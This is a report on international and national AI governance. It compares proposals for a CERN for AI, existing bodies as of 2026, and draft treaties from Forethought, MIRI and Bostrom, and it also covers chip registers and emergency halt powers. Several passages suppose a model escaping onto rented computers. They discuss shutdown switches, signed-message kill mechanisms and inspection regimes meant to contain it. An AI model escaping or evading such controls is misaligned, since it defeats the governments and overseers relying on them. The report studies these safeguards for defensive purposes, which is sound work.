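European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. People who want a "CERN for AI" mean very different things by it. Ho and colleagues propose a laboratory for safety research, with its own computers and access to companies' models. LAION, a non-profit that supports open AI research, called for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips for open-source work. Miotti's proposal, MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. A minister who endorsed "a CERN for AI" after an accident might therefore be endorsing either the open release of powerful models or a near-total ban on building them.

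CERN had no commercial rivals, and its results were safe to publish. In AI, private companies already have most of the leading researchers, models and computers. Ho and colleagues worry that a safety laboratory would draw researchers away from the companies where their advice is most needed, and that companies would refuse it access to their models for fear of leaks. They suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. They also point out that scientists can design many safety tests using ordinary online access to a model. Studying a model's internal workings requires the model itself, but an older and less sensitive one may be enough.

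Kaushik and Korda doubt that a large government project could greatly speed up safety research, because the Manhattan Project had a single goal and AI safety researchers do not agree on one. This is a good argument against a crash programme, but a weaker one against a laboratory like CERN, which supports many separate experiments.

Nobody could build such a laboratory during an emergency. A much smaller arrangement could be ready beforehand, with a few dozen security-cleared researchers, some reserved computing power and signed agreements with developers. It would let governments assess an unfamiliar model at short notice.

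Sharing access may be most useful as a bargaining tool. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for its members, and it could limit membership to countries that accepted safety rules. Stafford and Trager argue that countries far behind the leader have good reason to take such an offer, since they would lose the race anyway. Their argument does not apply to a close competitor, so the offer might persuade Indonesia but probably not China. A system powerful enough to attract members may also be dangerous to distribute.

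### One body or several

Matthijs Maas has since argued against looking for a single institutional blueprint. His 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, treats AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. He thinks this arrangement can let institutions experiment and learn from one another.

Chesterman reviews that book in an essay published in October 2026. He praises Maas for showing that AI governance does not start from nothing, but finds him too hopeful about fragmentation and too vague about who would do the building. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in 600 pages. A few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while governments control markets, infrastructure and chip exports. These groups have different incentives and no common plan.

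This is a problem for every model in the table, because treaties bind states, while private companies make most of the relevant decisions. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. An inspectorate or alert service needs national laws that require developers to admit inspectors or report an escape.

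A single body would give governments one place to call in an emergency and keep companies from seeking out the forum with the weakest rules. Separate bodies protect one function from the failure of another. If scientists and inspectors shared a budget, a state that resented the inspections could cut funding for the science too. Some functions still belong together. Ho and colleagues are willing to combine the scientific panel with the research project. The IAEA also benefited from combining functions, because its promotion of civilian nuclear power gave many countries a reason to accept its inspectors.

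When time is short, several narrow agreements are probably easier to reach than one large one, because governments can accept the parts they like. Someone still has to decide who should be contacted first in a crisis, and it would be sensible to settle that before dividing up the other responsibilities.

### Membership and location

Ho and colleagues think that broad membership is worth the delay when governments need lasting consensus, but that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first. Countries left out at the start may then be harder to bring in later. Exclusion is already an issue in AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven rich countries were party to all seven of the main international AI initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. The Next Web (2026) reported that the G7 had not consulted poorer countries about its "trusted partner" framework,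 and that China was meanwhile working through organisations that many of them belong to.

The right number of members depends on the body's function. By the UN panel's figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so two members might be enough to begin limiting frontier training. A warning system would be much less useful if it left out half the world, because a stolen model could turn up in any country with a data centre.

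The United Nations has nearly universal membership and more legitimacy with poorer countries than a club of rich countries would, but its support from powerful countries is weak. Chesterman recalls that when members discussed AI institutions in 2024, there was no appetite for anything ambitious and "even less money". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a UN debate in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported a global framework.

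Governments can also start with an informal arrangement outside the UN. World trade rules operated under a loose agreement for almost half a century before governments created the World Trade Organization, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggest a similar path for AI. In a crisis, a small group of countries would almost certainly act sooner than the UN. Its members could reduce the later problems of starting small by publishing terms on which any other country could join.

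### New body or extended mandate

Stix (2021) writes in *Foundations for the Future* that a new institution may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than an existing one that governments have to remodel against resistance. But in moments of unexpected change, governments often fall back on existing institutions and legal texts because they can react faster with them. A new body is therefore a realistic option in quiet periods but usually not in the first weeks of a crisis.

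Stix also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices about their purpose and membership limit what governments can do later. An AI agency that began by certifying chatbots might be poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents five years later. This favours giving existing organisations limited extra duties during the emergency and deciding on a permanent body afterwards. Maas and Villalobos add that states have come to prefer extending old institutions and making non-binding agreements, and that people who propose new agencies modelled on much older ones tend to overlook this.

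Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and gives the League of Nations, the United Nations and the IAEA as examples. The IPCC is an exception, because governments founded it without a comparable disaster. Governments may therefore be able to set up the lighter models now and keep designs for the more intrusive ones in reserve.

### What exists in late 2026

So far, governments have mostly built bodies that assess, discuss and advise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July, and its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers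 are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

The panel partly duplicates the International AI Safety Report (2026), whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The overlap may be useful, since governments would still have one assessment if political disputes undermined the other.

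The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. It gives member states a place to discuss AI but has no authority over developers. The G7, G20 and OECD do similar work among fewer countries. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

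The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has moved towards narrower technical work. In its mission statement, it aimed to align its members' research, testing and guidance. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain coordinates it, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice in testing AI, which developers are not required to follow.

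China has a new organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an initiative for infrastructure and skills in poorer countries, with no major Western democracy among its founders. But the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May to start a direct dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS at Tsinghua University. In September the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

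| Function | Who performs it internationally | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN panel, International AI Safety Report | Advice only |
| Build political agreement | UN Global Dialogue, G7, G20, OECD | Mostly non-binding |
| Set technical standards | Network of institutes, international standards organisations | Voluntary |
| Certify national regulators | **Nobody** | |
| Inspect developers or verify limits | **Nobody** | |
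| Warn other governments | American–Chinese channel, newly announced | Two countries |
| Coordinate containment across borders | **Nobody** | |
| Do safety research in a shared laboratory | **Nobody** | |
| Share access | World AI Cooperation Organization | New, and split along political lines |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control some AI inputs by restricting exports of chips or the machines that make them. These are national measures that a new government can reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending American controls to the weights of some advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce it.

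Coordinating containment would be the cheapest to start of the functions that nobody performs, but no existing organisation is an obvious home for it. The network of institutes has people who could judge whether an alert was plausible, but it does not include China. The new organisation in Shanghai does not include the United States, and the UN panel exists to write reports. The American–Chinese channel connects the two countries with most of the computing power, but the rented computers could be in a third country. A workable first version might be a small secretariat, with each willing government naming a duty officer. It could ask the institutes for a technical opinion while the country hosting the computers decided whether to suspend the account.

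## Drafting an international agreement in advance

Even a small alert service needs a text that governments can sign, with rules on who must report what, to whom and how soon. Chatham House calls texts that states prepare before a crisis "off-the-shelf" agreements, and sets three requirements for them. States must settle the core architecture beforehand. The other parts must be modular, so that negotiators can adapt the sector, members and institutions to the crisis that has happened, and amend the text later. Governments must also be ready to enforce the agreement through existing mechanisms, whether or not they add new ones.

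Few proposals for frontier AI are detailed enough to judge against these requirements. Two that come close have opposite aims. One would have the United States and its allies build AGI together, and the other would stop everyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A third proposal, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would replace most of the treaty with company shares.

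### What a draft has to settle

Chatham House wants states to use the first complete version of the agreement, which diplomats call a zero draft, to agree on the key obligations, the technical and political wording, the means of implementation and a general approach to compliance. Difficult questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty can wait until governments decide whether to bring the agreement into force. This lets a government help write the text without promising to adopt it.

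This advice is good for questions about costs but risky for questions about sovereignty, such as whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre, which is most of what an inspection treaty is for. Lilienthal's consultants left open when the United States would give up its atomic bombs, and this became one of the points on which Baruch and Gromyko could not agree. Drafters should instead settle a question early if its answer could make a government refuse the whole agreement. This test divides the questions for an AI agreement roughly as follows.

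| Clause | Settle in the draft | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which activity the agreement covers | Exemptions for particular uses |
| Definitions | What counts as training, and how to measure it | Lists of chips and equipment |
| Obligations | What each party must do or stop doing | Timetables for individual countries, as in the Kigali Amendment |
| Decisions | Who votes, by what majority, and who has a veto | Seats for later members |
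| Verification | Where inspectors may go, and who can refuse them | Instruments and procedures |
| Enforcement | Who decides that a party has broken the agreement | The exact penalties |
| Money | Who pays to get started | Long-term contributions |
| Start and end | Whether parties apply it before ratifying it, how they leave, when they must review it | Permanent arrangements |

The requirement to use existing institutions is easier to meet in some crises than in others. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's office for digital technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Neither step needs a treaty. For supervising frontier training, the closest existing institutions are export control offices, and both treaty drafts rely on trade restrictions to pressure countries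 that stay out.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

The plan for a joint AGI project borrows its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In August 1962 Congress committed the United States to building the network with other countries, without consulting any of them. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

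Votes depended on how much each country would use the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5. The Americans also needed 12.5 points from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

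The Europeans signed because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later, and the agreement obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. The Americans cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to build, and were willing to give up some control afterwards. The two sides could therefore postpone their argument about who should run the system in the long term. That argument took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973, twice as long as it had taken to get from the act of Congress to the interim agreement. By the time it ended, the satellites had been working for almost eight years. The final terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the network away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

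An interim text was only one reason Intelsat was negotiated so quickly. Forethought also points to the small number of negotiators and to American impatience for a victory in the space race. The United States kept the United Nations out of the talks, and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. American officials had given little thought to international arrangements before 1962, so Intelsat is evidence for signing a temporary agreement first, but not for drafting one years ahead.

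### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill based a proposal on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a treaty in plain English. He wrote it in case an event suddenly makes governments want such a project. He describes the work as unfinished, doesn't plan to pursue the subject, and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

The draft has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. To train any other model with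 more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (individual calculations), members would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

Countries that do not join are "in good standing" if they verifiably stay below the same limit and do not attack members. They receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members lose AI-related trade. China could buy its way in later, but MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

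Votes follow equity. The United States gets 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies get no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds, and the founders together hold 67 per cent, a third of a point more. The eight smaller founders would hold just under two points each on average, so if one of them refused, the United States would need votes from countries outside the founding group.

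That calculation counts all the equity. The treaty text sets votes "in proportion to equity" but does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total, and whether the allies have any power depends on that.

| What counts towards the total | American share | What the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 more points |
| Voting shares only, after companies buy all 23 points on sale | 67.5% (52 of 77) | Nobody |
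| Voting shares only, if the 10 points for countries in good standing have no votes either | 77.6% (52 of 67) | Nobody |

If unsold shares have no votes, the second row would also apply on the project's first day, before anyone had bought the shares on sale.

In his explanation of the plan, MacAskill offers a remedy by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders for major decisions. With nine founders, at least six would have to agree, whether or not the United States was one of them. He adds two physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. However, a model usually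 has to be decrypted to run, so this protects a stored model better than one in use.

The treaty text includes only one of these protections, the location of the data centres. If governments adopted that text unchanged and counted only voting shares, the United States alone could choose the developer, set the rules the AI must follow, exclude a country from membership and amend the treaty. This is probably an oversight in a rough draft, and one sentence would correct most of it. But officials in a hurry would copy the treaty and might never read the explanation, so a drafter should put every essential safeguard in the treaty's clauses.

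The treaty is also interim, and members must agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members expected the leader's advantage to shrink before they renegotiated. After AGI, the leader's advantage might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. The allies would be asking for better terms from a country that already had half of the world's most valuable machines. A review a fixed number of years after signing would give the allies a chance to negotiate earlier.

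### A draft to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Its governance team drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the articles, a commentary on each, and precedents from arms control. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time of writing, but they accept that the political will did not exist.

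The central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers show their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

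The ban starts at a level of training computation that some models public in 2025 had already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the team counts between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using those models. The limit is low because nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because it needs to leave a margin for better training methods.

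Developers' intentions are hard to prove, so the draft makes them irrelevant by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated national uranium enrichment the same way.

The parties would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits, because 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner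 would have to switch the chips off.

A limit on computation also requires a limit on research, since better methods reduce the computing power that developers need. If that requirement falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips within two years. After a few more years, ordinary home computers might be enough for the same training. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Parties would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape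 notice.

### Who can refuse an inspection

The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run the inspections. Its director could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The council must also agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site at short notice. Because the two powers that most need inspecting both sit on the council, either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues take these "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

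They would probably reply that neither country would sign without a veto, and that the treaty has other ways to catch cheating. The American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each run their own checks, and parties would have to protect whistle-blowers and offer them asylum. These measures would work well against a large secret data centre. The team thinks intelligence services can probably find sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, is unsure about 1,000, and expects sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Surprise inspections matter most for the smaller sites, and a party could refuse them.

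Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of these countries, or a party that broke the rules, worked towards superintelligence, the other parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. This wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or force against a country that never signed. MIRI's *Summary* of its AI governance research warns that a world in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects could end in war. An agreement between the two strongest powers would lower the risk of war between them but might raise it for everyone else.

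Critics also object that a treaty tracking chips and researchers for decades would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. Their answer is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. For anyone else, the treaty would bring definite harm from surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

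The draft also relies partly on the team's judgement in August 2025 that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence. The treaty therefore restricts training and leaves the use of older models mostly alone. Officials who took up the text today would have to reassess that judgement, and if it no longer held, they would need to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them. The drafters expect such changes. They call their numbers guesses and suggest moving many of them to annexes, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

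### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model much closer to current practice, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies' products and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the plan and described it so that others could compare it with the alternatives.

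Bostrom thinks that a share certificate may be worth more to a foreign investor than a seat in an international organisation. His case rests largely on American law. If Congress passes an act that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the act, and the other countries have no remedy in those courts. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Property has stronger protection because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue.

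He acknowledges that there are exceptions. Emergency laws have allowed presidents to freeze foreign assets during national security crises, and a government that feared a rival's AI would have good reason to use them. The Fifth Amendment also protects the value of the shares much better than the influence that comes with them, so a foreign fund that lost its shares might get its money back but would no longer have any say over the AI. Scher and colleagues cite the same amendment as a way for the United States to take over private chips if it pays for them.

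Bostrom also suggests technical protection. Several foreign countries would each have a cryptographic key, and the data centres would keep running only while they received signed messages from enough of those countries. If two thirds of the countries had to stop sending messages before the machines halted, no single country could shut the project down. This system is also harder to defeat than an off switch, because cutting the cable would stop the machines too.

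Bostrom argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For an American-owned project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. But control could be much more concentrated than ownership, because he also suggests that some shares could have 1,000 votes and others one. At that ratio, founders with 1 per cent of the shares would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the ratio is only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but existing owners would have a strong incentive to ask for something like it.

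A reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. One reply was that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax them more, for instance by an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion. A tax close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation and defeat the plan.

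### How the three compare

| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI's agreement | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two years, if it went as well as Intelsat | Probably years of talks, then 120 days to declare chips | Can begin at once |
| American consent | Possible, since it keeps most of the control | Unlikely without severe alarm, since it gives up the lead | Most likely |
| Chinese consent | Unlikely, since China is not a founder | Possible if both powers are alarmed | Not needed, but China would keep its own projects |
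| Who gains power | The United States, with some checks by allies | The American and Chinese governments | Shareholders and the host government |
| Hardest thing to reverse | AGI itself, once the project has built it | Surveillance of chips and researchers | Investors' claims on the profits |

Open global investment would clearly be faster to set up because the companies and courts already exist. The promises that distinguish it from current practice would take longer, since binding ones need legislation or treaties. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent talks, so MIRI's draft would need far stronger political pressure to be useful in a crisis. To address this, the team proposes building up in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A government that wanted to act within weeks could use only those first stages.

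American consent depends on how close officials think AGI is. Forethought lists what the allies could offer (money, researchers and a secure supply of chips) and what they could threaten, such as refusing to sell the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill admits many of these threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed another country was about to leave them powerless. The MIRI draft depends on American and Chinese leaders coming to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. An accident that frightened both countries would help that draft, while MacAskill's might benefit from evidence that one country was about to win the race to AGI.

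China is a difficulty for all three proposals. MIRI's draft would give China the most, a veto equal to that of the United States, but it would also require developers to show inspectors their training code and data, which Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept. The draft would bar inspectors from removing data from the site, which might ease some of the concern about theft. Bostrom's plan requires nothing of China. He accepts that the chance to buy shares is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their own projects, but he hopes it would make them less desperate.

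Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Beijing claims it as part of China, so any draft must address Taiwan's status. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, but lets it join later as "Chinese Taipei". Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their solution is more useful to a drafter because it has already worked and doesn't require settling Taiwan's status first.

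The deepest disagreement is over whether anyone should build AGI soon. MacAskill thinks a project far ahead of its rivals could afford to pause for a few months at dangerous moments, and he would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for that control. MIRI's team replies that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that solving the problem may take decades. MIRI's treaty gives up enormous benefits for little if a few months are enough, but if they aren't, the joint project reaches disaster sooner and with more computing power. Drafting can't settle this disagreement, so a menu of options should probably include both kinds of agreement.

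The same disagreement affects how reversible each plan is. States can lift a ban on training later, and they could restart quickly because the MIRI draft lets them keep their chips. For the same reason, a country that left the agreement could start racing at once, and the MIRI team admits that other countries might then have little time to respond. MacAskill's treaty can expire, but the AI it had produced would still exist. Under Bostrom's plan, the guarantees that reassure foreign investors would also stop a later government from taking over the companies if it decided that private ownership had been a mistake.

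### Parts that several agreements could share

The two draft treaties share many requirements. Under either one, somebody must know where the large clusters of chips are, measure how much computation a training run uses, and be able to stop a data centre. Drafters could write these provisions as separate modules, as Chatham House recommends, and attach them to whichever agreement governments want. MIRI supports a version of this. If states will not agree to a halt, it would have them first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development if they ever decide to. Governments could agree to build one even if they hold different views about the danger.

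The training limit cannot be a neutral module of this kind. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and the choice between them determines whether companies can keep developing better models. Leaving the number blank would hide the main disagreement until the end of the talks. A register of large chip clusters does not require agreement on a training limit, and it could start with the biggest data centres and expand to smaller ones as inspectors gained experience. Scher and colleagues describe such a schedule, with ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. They warn that phasing in declarations would give cheats more time to hide their chips, but this may be acceptable in a first agreement between rivals.

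## Preparing national bodies and legal powers

Without a rival's consent, a government can count the chips on its territory, hire people who know how to test frontier models, require developers to report accidents, and pass a law that lets a minister order a dangerous system switched off. These measures do little about models running abroad. But most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so US law alone could cover a large part of the problem.

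### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend the time learning to regulate it well. The argument has four premises. First, developers may build "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Third, a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology will start too late. The last premise matters most, because waiting would do little harm if an agency could hire experts and learn its job in a few weeks.

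Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should put almost unlimited money and effort into preparation, even into measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, because the stakes are so high. The only downside they take seriously is harm to innovation. They would start now on developer reports to a government agency, whistleblower protection, secure channels for sharing information, government testing of models, better security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and faster hiring. They would leave licensing and bans on research until the need is clear. They also want Congress to decide on federal rules before it overrides state laws.

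Someone who wants binding rules today could object that this gives developers what they want. Reporting costs the companies very little, and each year without restrictions leaves them richer and better able to fight the next bill. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures can pass while a ban on frontier development is out of reach, at least for now, so even people who want a ban should support the measures in the meantime. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) accepts that the strategy does not go far enough from this point of view, but thinks it is still better than the status quo.

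That is a fair reply about the next year or two, but Winter and Bullock's own evidence makes the longer delay look risky. They argue against suspending state AI laws in the hope of a federal one, since only 27 bills became law in 2023. By the same reasoning, a Congress that puts off restrictions may fail to pass them when it needs them. Winter and Bullock mention one solution, which is to enact a rule now that takes effect only if a stated condition occurs. Without some rules of this kind, a government could know exactly what was wrong but have no legal way to stop it.

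### What to enact and what can wait

| Option | Enact or set up beforehand | Leave for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis mandate for the safety institute | A right to examine any frontier model within hours, and money for the extra work | Which models to examine |
| Information-gathering powers | A duty to report accidents and test results, and protection for employees who report dangers | Questions about a particular model |
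| Register of large chip holdings | A duty on owners to declare chips and report sales | Limits on how owners use them |
| Legislative committee on AGI | A vote to create it, with staff and the power to summon witnesses | The laws it recommends |
| Reserve staff and testing capacity | Security clearances, contracts, conflict-of-interest rules and secure computers | Calling people up |
| Dormant power to halt or restrict | Who may order what, on what evidence, for how long, and with what appeal | Which model to stop |

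Chatham House's proposed crisis mandate for safety institutes does not specify what an institute could order. It should probably be very little. An institute could have the right to examine a model and a duty to give ministers its judgement within a set number of hours, while a minister decides whether to act. Companies would then have less reason to hide things from the institute in ordinary times. The drawback is a delay between the finding and the order. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no founding statute, though a House committee voted in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart, and the Department of Homeland Security is an example of the danger of adding duties without money.

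A mandate is of little use if the warning arrives late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests copying the system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper proposes such a channel for a government-run AGI project, but private developers could use one too. Officials could build it without legislation, but would need a law to make developers use it.

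The power to gather information from AI developers should have its own statute, as recent American history shows. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in wartime, to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule requiring regular reports. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. But some conservatives disputed the use of a wartime law, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

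The statute should probably let a regulator decide which models it covers. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill failed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the definition much faster than a legislature. Developers' employees are another source of information, but California's current frontier AI law adds whistleblower protection only for those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer who noticed a danger by accident would have to rely on more general laws.

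Reports on models also don't reveal what each company would do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that a public authority publish crisis scenarios and have developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their planned responses. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. An organisation that failed to follow its plan could forfeit a bond. For the model on rented computers, the cloud company's plan would show beforehand whether it would suspend an account at the developer's request or wait for a court order. Companies prefer to avoid committing themselves in advance, as Mengesha acknowledges, so few would file useful plans without a legal duty or a reward.

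Marsh proposes the chip register and the committee in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the group's staff tentatively agree with the post. The register would record the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain performance. Marsh thinks the government could already use the Defense Production Act to require American owners to supply this information. Intelligence agencies could find many of the foreign chips, because large data centres give off a lot of heat.

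Marsh would also prepare to convert data centres so that they could run approved models but not train new ones. AI companies would fight any plan to unplug their chips, because running models for customers is their main source of revenue. A conversion would let them keep most of that income. It would also stop an escaped model from running at a converted site, since that model would not be on the approved list. The plan is meant for a crisis several years away, because the equipment still has to be developed and tested and the government would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

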